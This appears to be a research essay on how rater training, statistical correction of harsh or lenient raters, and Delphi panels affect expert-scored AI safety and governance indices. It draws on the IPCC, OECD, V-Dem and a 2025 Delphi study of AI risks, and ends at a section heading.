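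These results may not carry over to AI panels. In a typical experiment, undergraduates with little experience of rating watch short videos of managers at work. Experienced professionals may have less to learn from training, or firmer habits. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found that training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of training.

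Weak comparison groups may also have made the training look more effective than it is. *Rater training* reports an experiment that used a more rigorous control group to separate the effects of the training's different parts, and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. If an index's raters have little time for training, they should probably spend it scoring practice cases rather than listening to a lecture about the rubric.

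The gains in accuracy from training last at least two weeks, according to *Frame of reference rater training issues* (Roch and O'Sullivan, 2003) and *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2017). Two weeks might cover one round of scoring, but the AI Safety Index comes out about every six months. Its organisers could not safely assume that training for one edition would still work for the next.

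### The word "likely" at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, needs consistent judgements from a much larger group. The current round of reports has 664 authors and review editors, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026). They work in chapter teams across many disciplines, and a finding one team calls "likely" should be about as probable as a "likely" finding in any other chapter.

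*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for expressing certainty, which the IPCC still uses. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Likelihood has seven terms, each with a range of probabilities, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

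The note also requires authors to describe the evidence behind each key finding in a "traceable account." Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own assessments before any discussion.

Readers often interpret probability words differently from how they are defined. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers what probability each of 13 IPCC sentences was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also click to open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

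| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

The share of estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence included numbers. The table of definitions helped much less. Volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probability that each term could mean. For the four terms above, only 13.5% of these ranges fitted the IPCC's definitions when the table was available, compared with 6.1% when it wasn't. These results suggest printing each score's definition next to the item in an AI index, rather than in a separate guide.

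Awkward wording may partly explain the poor result for "very unlikely". To balance the terms, the researchers reworded some statements as double negatives, such as one that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

However, the main finding held up in a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, in which Budescu, Por and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) reports almost 11,000 responses and says that the public in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words reduced the error and made the terms' meanings more alike across languages.

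Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. When researchers based new boundaries on how American readers understood the words, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's boundaries. But changing the definitions would make "very likely" mean something different in old and new reports, which is a form of rubric drift.

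IPCC authors do not always follow the official definitions of likelihood terms. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors to give probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely". When the term came with "high confidence", 50% of the ranges for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell within the official limits. With "medium confidence", 18% and 20% did. Many authors apparently moved the probability towards 50% when confidence was lower, although confidence is not a probability under the IPCC's guidance.

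Use of the guidance also varied by field. In the same survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the confidence rules always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only a few hundred authors took part and many skipped questions, so the percentages are uncertain. But in *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood also describes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently. Janzwood interviewed authors about what confused them. The guidance note defines the terms but has no scored examples for authors to practise on, and Kause and colleagues recommend training.

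### A rubric for safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators in total, for judging companies' policies on catastrophic risk. Two of the criteria are credibility (whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it) and compliance (whether the company is likely to follow it). Raters grade the policy from A to F on each criterion. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because high grades on other criteria should not make up for a failure on credibility.

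"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to use its rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade the criteria separately, and the organisers report the average and the spread. In a Delphi study, participants see a summary of the group's grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their own grades. In an audit, a small team gets access to staff and confidential documents. An audit gives raters the best evidence about compliance, which outsiders can hardly judge from a published policy, but the company has to cooperate.

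A larger panel would average out random differences between raters, but it would not clarify the grade definitions. A C means that a policy satisfies the "core aspects" of a criterion, has "notable" room for improvement and shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes". A rater may think a policy earns a B on the first point and a D on the last. Alaga and colleagues expect the middle grades to be hard to tell apart, and warn that raters may score inconsistently.

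The rubric contains no sample commitments, so anyone using it would first have to find example policies for each grade. A think-aloud pilot would also help. The paper's overview of the indicators gives the same question for "clarity" and "comprehensiveness", whether the company describes its commitments comprehensively. The main text defines clarity correctly, but a rater who worked only from the overview would judge comprehensiveness twice and never judge clarity.

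### Computer scientists rate AI for the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) spent several years trying to get experts to agree on what AI can do. To compare AI with human skills, it asked computer scientists whether current AI could answer questions from tests designed for people, including its own tests of adults' literacy and numeracy. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the method changed.

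In a 2016 pilot, experts discussed the questions in person for two days and rated each one Yes, No or Maybe. They had to imagine a team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, experts rated the questions online and then met for three hours. Some had imagined a system built for those particular questions, while others had judged whether AI had the general skill that the questions represented. Some also thought $1 million was unrealistic.

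For later rounds, the OECD wrote a guide to what each test measured and how examiners scored it, with sample questions. The OECD also told experts to imagine one system for the whole test, and it dropped the limits on time and money in the later occupational exercise. Experts endorsed a new scale for rating their confidence that AI could do a task, and agreed to explain their ratings.

Agreement improved between 2016 and the 2021–22 rounds for literacy but not for numeracy, and kappa was generally low. Baret and colleagues suggest that experts still understood the task differently and that specialists in language, for example, did not know the latest results in computer vision. Unlike the examples in frame-of-reference training, the guide's sample questions showed experts what the test was like but not how to rate an AI system's ability to pass it.

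Experts agreed more in the meetings than in their ratings. On numeracy, their comments and discussion showed that they broadly agreed about what AI could do. The OECD invited them to revise their ratings after the meeting, but none did, even though many had said during the discussion how they would change them. This makes it hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or just gone along with the group. A second round of private ratings would have helped to show which.

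The OECD struggled to recruit more raters. It approached about 190 experts and graduate students for a larger survey on a science test, and 33 completed it. Offering €800 to some of the experienced researchers helped. The project eventually turned to direct measures of AI performance, such as benchmark results, which the experts had repeatedly cited to justify their ratings. If an AI system can take the test itself, there is less reason to train people to guess its score. AI indexes could also measure some indicators directly, for example by sending a report to a company's security contact and recording whether anyone replies.

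### Agreement or conformity?

Critics could object that training only teaches raters to copy the trainer. Studies of frame-of-reference training usually measure accuracy by comparing raters' scores with experts' target scores, and the trainer has just taught raters to think like those experts. If the experts are wrong, good training will spread their mistake, and raters who adopt it will be scored as more accurate. A qualifying test can make this worse by removing raters who disagree with the experts.

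*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, similarly argues that the organisation's standard certainty terms sideline research that does not fit the scales, including interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge. One author surveyed by Kause and colleagues asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A team trained to attach a probability to every finding might leave such questions out. The IPCC's guidance lets authors describe the evidence and agreement without giving a probability, but the chapter argues that findings without standard certainty terms are less likely to count as "key".

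Publishers sometimes need raters to conform to the rubric. If a rubric awards a point for a published whistleblowing policy, a rater who withholds the point because the policy is weak is scoring something else, and readers will misunderstand the score. Training can prevent this without convincing raters that the rubric is right. A rater can apply the definition and object to it in a separate comment, which the publisher can print.

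This defence is weaker for broad judgements, such as whether a company's safety effort matches the danger. A trainer who teaches one answer to that question may hide a real disagreement, as a rule requiring disclaimers would have done among the psychiatrists. Organisers should set target scores only for cases on which experts with different outlooks independently agree, and report the spread of opinion on the rest. They should also ask raters who fail the qualifying test to explain their answers, since they may have misread the rubric or found a fault in it.

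An index's publisher could test how much its scores depend on who trains the raters. Two teams with different views of AI risk would each set target scores for the same example cases and train a randomly chosen half of the raters. All the raters would then score the same new companies. If the two halves gave similar scores, the choice of trainer would matter little. If each half's scores leaned towards its trainers' views, high agreement within either half would be weak evidence of how good the companies' practices were.

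## How statistical models correct for harsh and lenient raters

Even after training, one rater may be harsher than another. If the two score different sets of companies, this distorts the ranking. A statistician can correct for it if both raters scored at least one of the same companies. Suppose two raters score companies out of 100. Rater A scores companies 1, 2 and 3, and Rater B scores companies 3 and 4.

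| Company | Rater A | Rater B | Average | Corrected to A's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | – | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 4 | – | 50 | 50 | 65 |

B gave company 3 a score 15 points lower than A did. If B is that much harsher with every company, A would have given company 4 a 65. Company 4 has the lowest average, but the correction puts it in second place, ten points ahead of company 2. Lowering A's scores by 15 would produce the same ranking as raising B's, because the scores show only how far apart the raters are, not whose standard is right.

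If B had not scored company 3, the correction would be impossible, because B's 50 for company 4 could equally well come from a harsh rater or a weak company. Two raters with no shared case can still be compared through a third rater who shares a case with each of them, but each additional linking rater adds error.

A correction based on a single shared case is imprecise. Company 4's ten-point lead depends on four scores, one each for companies 2 and 4 and two for company 3. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lead has a standard error of 10 points. Ten shared companies would reduce that to about 7.4.

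B may also have been strict only with company 3, perhaps because of its military contracts. The correction would then give company 4 up to 15 points it didn't earn. If A and B had both rated several companies, the statistician could check whether the gap between their scores stayed roughly the same.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam researchers use the many-facet Rasch model to make this correction for many raters and questions at once. It builds on a 1960 model of test results by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains that it adds further variables, or "facets", to the two in an ordinary test model. For an AI index, the facets would be the company, the indicator and the rater:

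log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B*ₙ − *D*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ − *F*ₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ the probability of the score one step lower. The left side is therefore the log odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores.
- *B*ₙ is the quality of company *n*.
- *D*ᵢ is the difficulty of indicator *i*, or how hard it is to score well on it.
- *C*ⱼ is the harshness of rater *j*, which exam researchers usually call severity.
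- *F*ₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*.

For a yes/no indicator there is only one step, and *F* can be set to zero. If a company has a quality of 1.0 and the indicator has a difficulty of 0.2, the log odds of a yes from a harsh rater (*C* = 0.5) are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, a probability of 57%. With a lenient rater (*C* = −0.5), the probability is 79%. For an excellent company with a quality of 4.0, the two probabilities are 96% and 99%. A harsh rater thus lowers the probability of a yes much more for an average company than for an excellent one. A flat correction of 15 points would ignore this difference.

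A computer program finds the values that best explain all the observed scores together. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* stresses that the model treats raters as independent experts rather than "scoring machines". The model therefore still works when raters disagree about a company, as long as each rater's harshness is stable.

Individual raters of the German exam TestDaF were harsher on some criteria than on others. A statistician can estimate each rater's harshness on each criterion separately, but needs many more scores to do so. The same problem would affect a comparison of domains in the AI Safety Index, because reviewers who graded more than one domain could link the domains only if they were equally harsh in each.

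The model also assumes that every rater ranks companies in roughly the right order. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that, in educational assessment, the model assumes better students are more likely to pass with any rater, however harsh. A rater who rewards polished documents over good practice would violate this assumption, and correcting for harshness would not help.

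### Experts with their own thresholds

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a more flexible model. Over 5,000 experts have helped it score countries on elections, courts, the media and other aspects of democracy. About five experts, working separately, answer each question for each country and year. Most experts score only one country, so V-Dem has the same difficulty as an index of national AI governance.

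V–Dem experts rate how free a country is from political killings by the state, from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) note in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that one expert may describe this freedom as "somewhat" respected (a 2) where another would describe the same level of freedom as "mostly" respected (a 3).

In their model, each country has a true level *z* on a continuous scale. An expert perceives *z* with some error, then chooses a score by comparing that perception with a set of personal thresholds. The probability of a score of *k* is:

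*P*(score = *k*) = Φ((τₖ − *z*) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − *z*) / σ)

Here τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's lower and upper thresholds for that score, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a country's true level is 0.5 and both experts have a σ of 0.5. Bob gives a 3 or higher to anything he perceives as above 0.3, and Mary to anything she perceives as above 0.8. Bob then has a 66% chance of giving the country at least a 3, and Mary has a 27% chance. Because each expert has a separate threshold for every step, the model can also describe someone who is strict about awarding a 4 but lenient about awarding a 2. The basic Rasch model can't describe such a rater because it gives each rater only one level of harshness.

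Experts with a smaller σ are more reliable, so the model gives their scores more weight. Bob's σ is 0.5, so if the country's true level rises from 0.5 to 1.5, his probability of giving at least a 3 rises from 66% to 99%. If his σ were 2, that probability would rise only from 54% to 73%, and we would learn much less about the country from his scores.

V-Dem cannot observe an expert's errors, so its model estimates them from disagreement with other experts. An expert who scores a country higher when colleagues score it lower will seem unreliable and count for less in the estimates. This is usually sensible, but it penalises an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

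Long stable periods could make experts look more reliable than they are. If five experts give a country a 4 for each of 60 years, each expert has probably made one judgement about the whole period rather than 60 separate ones. V-Dem therefore counts any stretch in which no expert changes a score as a single observation.

For each country and year, V-Dem publishes a best estimate and an interval that has a 68% probability of containing the true level, according to the model. The interval is wider when there are fewer experts or they disagree more. Pemstein and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that users can be reasonably confident of a change if the intervals for two years do not overlap. Intervals like these would help readers of the AI Safety Index judge small changes in a company's score.

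The index's panel is probably too small for V-Dem's full model. Seven reviewers who each graded nine companies in six domains would produce 378 grades. The scale from A+ to F has 13 levels, which means 12 thresholds for each reviewer, so the model would have to estimate 84 thresholds as well as the quality of the companies. A Rasch model with one harshness value for each reviewer would be more realistic.

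### Links between countries

Experts on the same country usually score the same years, so V-Dem can easily compare their thresholds. To compare experts on different countries, it asks some of them to score a second country over a long period. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) report 600 to 700 of these "bridge coders" in *V-Dem Methodology v16*. Another 350 experts scored several extra countries for a single date, usually in 2012.

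The single-date scores made some countries' estimates jump in the year that the visiting experts scored, because the visitors saw the country quite differently from its regular experts. V-Dem now uses these scores to estimate thresholds but leaves them out of the country's own estimate. An AI index that borrowed experts from other countries for one edition could create similar jumps.

Even with these links, Coppedge and colleagues found that V-Dem did not have enough shared cases to make countries fully comparable. The project has therefore used anchoring vignettes since 2015–16. These are short descriptions of invented cases, with no country or year named, that any expert can score without special knowledge. The first batch of 116 vignettes covered 31 questions and went to 599 experts from 94 countries. The writers aim for cases near the border between two scores, where experts' thresholds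 are most likely to matter. V-Dem replaces vignettes that experts order inconsistently, including about a fifth of them in 2018.

A vignette for AI governance might describe a country whose law requires risk assessments for AI in public services, but whose regulator has 12 staff and has never imposed a fine. If one expert rates the country's enforcement 3 out of 4 and another rates it 1, they probably have different standards, because both have the same facts. The method assumes that experts judge their own countries by the standards they apply to the invented one. An expert who makes allowances for a familiar regulator's small budget would rate the vignette more strictly than the real case.

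V-Dem fills the remaining gaps by assuming that an expert's thresholds are close to the average for experts on the same country, and that this average is close to the world average. Pemstein and colleagues call their choice of how close "somewhat arbitrary". The model also starts each country's estimate from its experts' average score, weighted by how confident they said they were. When the model used a more usual starting point in the middle of the scale, it pulled some northern European countries towards the middle, even though their experts had given them perfect scores. But if a country has few links to others, its estimate stays near the raw average, and the model doesn't correct any harshness its experts share.

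### National AI governance indices

The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores how well countries protect people's rights as AI spreads. The second edition came out in July 2026 and compares 135 countries, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. For the first edition, 160 researchers and 15 organisations helped gather data on 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research that supported the project.

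For its second edition, the Global Index on Responsible AI sought independent research organisations to lead data collection in one or more countries. Its *Invitation to Collaborate*, addressed to potential partners in Europe and North America, mentions about 20 hours of training. The training should help contributors find the right evidence and understand the rubric, but its length alone does not show how much their standards still differ.

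The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, rates countries' AI policies against democratic values and sorts the countries into tiers. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, began in 2021 with 30 countries and 12 metrics. The next edition covered 50 countries and drew on more than 100 experts in almost 40 countries. By the time of Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, the report covered 80 countries. CAIDP lists the 2026 edition in three volumes, and the edition was on the agenda of its *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* in Washington that April.

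With only 12 metrics, small differences in harshness can add up. Suppose each metric earned full, half or no credit, and one expert gave a country half credit on four metrics where another would have given full credit. The country would lose 2 points out of 12, which could move it down a tier.

Contributors' home countries may also affect the scores. V-Dem tested whether experts' age, sex, education and other personal characteristics predicted how they scored countries. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin did so consistently, and that experts from a country scored it more harshly than foreign experts did. An AI index that used local researchers for some countries and foreigners for others could therefore make the countries scored by locals look worse governed. V-Dem aims for at least three of every five experts on a country to be nationals or permanent residents, which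 makes the mix more similar across countries.

A reader comparing two countries in either AI index should check whether any contributor scored both, or whether all contributors scored some common cases. If neither is true, the scores can't be used to correct for harsh or lenient contributors, however well they were trained. A central editor who reviews every country may notice some inconsistencies but, like SaferAI's reviewers, may anchor on the original score if they see it first.

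Adding common cases need not take long. If a contributor takes ten minutes to score a vignette, ten vignettes would take less than two hours, a small addition to 20 hours of training. Organisations that cover several countries could also independently score one of each other's countries. The publisher could use these extra scores to estimate agreement as well as harshness.

### Have V-Dem's experts become more pessimistic?

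Political scientists have argued about whether experts became harsher at the same time, in an exchange that included Little and Meng's *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem and other projects report that democracy has declined globally in recent years. Little and Meng compared expert scores with more objective indicators, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in those indicators. They suggested that news about threats to democracy may have led experts to score their countries more harshly. In their reply to critics, they say they wanted to provoke a debate, not settle how democracy had changed.

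V-Dem's researchers responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), where they argued that Little and Meng's indicators measure something different from V-Dem's. Among countries that scored at least 0.4 out of 1 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.16. Elected leaders can weaken courts, the press and civil society without stuffing ballot boxes, and a count of election results may miss this. Little and Meng had anticipated this argument and pointed out that ruling parties were not winning more often, though they should be if leaders were getting better at subtle attacks on democracy.

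Knutsen and colleagues also doubt that general pessimism would have much effect on V-Dem's scores. Experts answer narrow questions, such as how much violence there was during an election, and each possible score has a written definition. If only one or two of a country's experts become more pessimistic, the model will probably treat them as less reliable and give their scores less weight. But the researchers concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the model probably could not adjust. They report that their tests found no evidence of this.

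V-Dem also found that experts' standards can depend on the period they study. The historians who scored the years before 1900 also scored the first two decades of the twentieth century, which other experts had already scored. Many of the historians gave those decades higher scores than the other experts had, probably because they were comparing them with a less democratic past. V-Dem could correct for this only because the two groups had scored some of the same years. It now asks new experts on recent years to score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, to give them a longer perspective.

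*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pessimism with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked roughly half of the experts about the worldwide trend before asking about their own country, and asked the rest afterwards. If thinking about the world makes experts gloomier about their own country, the first group should have given more negative answers about it.

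On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average and the second group at 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the effect −0.11 to 0.02). For comparison, the experts also rated trends in their country's restaurants. Those who had first thought about global democracy rated the restaurant trends 0.08 lower, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take these results as a sign that experts can keep global trends separate from local ones on the subject they know best.

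That reading is generous, because the confidence interval for democracy includes effects larger than the effect estimated for restaurants. The study therefore does not establish that experts are less influenced by gloom when they rate their own subject. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak substitute for years of bad news, which both groups had already read. Marquardt and colleagues call for stronger tests.

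Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the scores those experts had given V-Dem for 2012 and 2023. On indicators of liberal democracy, experts who were more pessimistic about the world recorded larger declines than other experts for the same country. Marquardt and colleagues consider the effect small. Changes can range from −1 to 1, and the researchers predict a median change of −0.03 for a panel as pessimistic as the real one and 0.04 for an equally optimistic panel.

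But the average change the surveyed experts recorded on these indicators was also only −0.03. The regression implies that a panel with neutral views of the world would have recorded changes about 0.03 higher. If pessimism caused the whole association, it could explain nearly all of the average decline, but not a collapse of democracy in a single country. Marquardt and colleagues point out that the causation could also run the other way, because experts who see democracy failing in the country they know best may assume that the rest of the world is similar.

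Two further studies give some support to each side. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of the suspected bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy, but did not test for it directly. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) related observable facts to expert-based scores and concluded that the average level of democracy had either stayed the same or declined modestly. Some of these researchers also work on V-Dem, so the result does not come solely from outside critics. Large changes in particular countries are much better established than a small change in the world average.

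### Why a shared bias stays in the estimate

A simplified equation shows why better modelling of the same scores cannot settle the dispute:

score = *z* − *h* − *b* + error

Here *z* is a country's true level in a given year, *h* is an expert's own harshness and *b* is the extra harshness that all experts share that year. Experts who score the same country have different values of *h*, so the model can estimate the differences between them. But *z* and *b* appear in every score only as *z* − *b*. Scores fall by 5 points on average whether governance gets 5 points worse or all the experts become 5 points stricter, so adding more experts does not separate *z* from *b*.

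In the example of four companies, suppose that raters A and B both start scoring 10 points lower. Their scores for Company 3 still differ by 15 points, and the corrected ranking stays the same. All four companies appear to have become worse, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that the raters had become harsher instead.

V-Dem's model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years, so it does not estimate gradual changes in standards. An index could detect such a change by having the same raters score the same vignettes in every edition, mixed with new ones so that the repeated ones are harder to remember. The invented country in a repeated vignette stays the same, so if its average score falls, the raters have probably become stricter. Re-scoring old evidence about real companies works the same way.

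Vignettes cannot reveal every shared bias, because they give the experts the facts to score. If all the experts on a country have read the same report exaggerating the failings of its AI regulator, they may score the country too low even though the report hasn't changed how they score the vignettes. Finding that mistake requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the regulator's records of inspections and fines.

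## How Delphi panels revise their estimates of AI risk

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. This gives a panel a way to check its reasoning about future AI risks, since its estimates can't yet be compared with records of actual harm.

### Delphi and IDEA

In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early Delphi experiment. In the classic version, the experts never meet. Each answers the questions alone and explains the answers in writing. The organisers then send everyone an anonymised summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each expert may revise or keep their answers. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the organisers combine the final answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the same procedure with language models in place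 of the experts and the organisers.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. Other panelists' written reasons can help someone who misread a definition or missed a study. But the summary of the panel's answers also shows what the majority thinks, and an expert with an unusual view may move towards the majority without learning anything.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. Experts study the question, make a private estimate, discuss everyone's estimates as a group, and then privately make a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. A live discussion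 lets experts question each other's reasons, but it removes some anonymity because they can hear who is arguing for what.

IDEA also asks four questions about each quantity:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses questions that ask people for a range, and then how sure they are of it, to reduce overconfidence. Naming the range first may help people notice that they know less than they thought.

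Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a criminal group can break into a company's network. Both give a range of 20% to 60% and a best guess of 35%, but one is 80% confident in the range and the other only 50%. To compare them, the organisers have to convert both ranges to the same confidence level. A simple way is to stretch the less confident expert's range by 80/50, or 1.6, on each side of the best guess. The lower end moves from 15 to 24 points below 35%, and the upper end from 25 to 40 points above it. The new range is 11% to 75%, which reflects this expert's greater uncertainty.

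### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a three-round Delphi study comparing 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through a database of researchers and conference attendees, nominations by colleagues, a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

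The researchers invited 826 people, found through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more about AI than other experts. Of the panellists who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine of all the panellists said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

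The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings, other panellists' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. In total, 214 panellists (79%) completed all three rounds.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight risks. A risk could look worse than others just because its raters were more pessimistic. Many panellists rated several risks, so a statistician could use the overlap to estimate how much this affected the ranking.

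One question in the study avoids the problem because all the panellists chose from all 24 risks, picking up to three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may choose vivid risks outside their own field, or may worry about harms that the severity scale does not capture. A difference between the two groups of raters could also explain part of the gap.

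### One hundred points across five levels of harm

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. A panellist who assigned 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points to the levels, from negligible to catastrophic, would be estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, this panellist's average severity would be 3.25.

The researchers defined each level for ten areas of harm. Three of them show how the scale works:

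| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
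| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Panellists answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

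The risk with the highest average was "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can, for example, design weapons, deceive people or hack computers. Its average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with mitigations. The order of the most severe risks means little, however, because the top three had the same average severity of 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44.

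Averages also hide the study's sharpest disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that most panellists expected roughly "substantial" harm but differed widely on the chance of catastrophe.

For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval measures uncertainty about the average, but it also allows a rough estimate of how widely the answers varied. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in this risk answered, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points. Because probabilities cannot be negative, no answer can be more than 21.5 points below the average, so a spread this large means some panellists put the chance of catastrophe at nearly 50% or higher.

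### Different catastrophes on one scale

Some of this disagreement may come from the definitions. The scale treats a financial loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An expert who thinks first about money will therefore find a catastrophe easier to imagine than an expert who thinks first about deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

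The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but participants in a pilot with six experts said this was too low. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the task harder, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

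The scale does not specify whether $100 billion means one disaster or the total of many small losses over five years. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information use $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five. These anonymous comments may all come from one person, who argued that such losses already exceed the threshold. If small losses are added up this way, a catastrophe is almost certain. Another expert could expect the same losses and still give a low probability, because the wording for catastrophic financial loss also mentions "economic collapse", which many separate scams would not cause.

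These ambiguities weaken the study's most prominent result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison makes sense only if the experts and the frameworks define catastrophe similarly. Saeri and colleagues warn in the paper that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%. Although the result is good evidence that this panel was seriously worried, it only weakly supports the claim that any particular risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people.

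In a second Delphi study, researchers could first settle the scale, as Saeri and colleagues propose. They could also ask separately about deaths, financial losses and political harm, so that experts would not have to decide how many dollars equal a death.

### Consensus at the end of the scale

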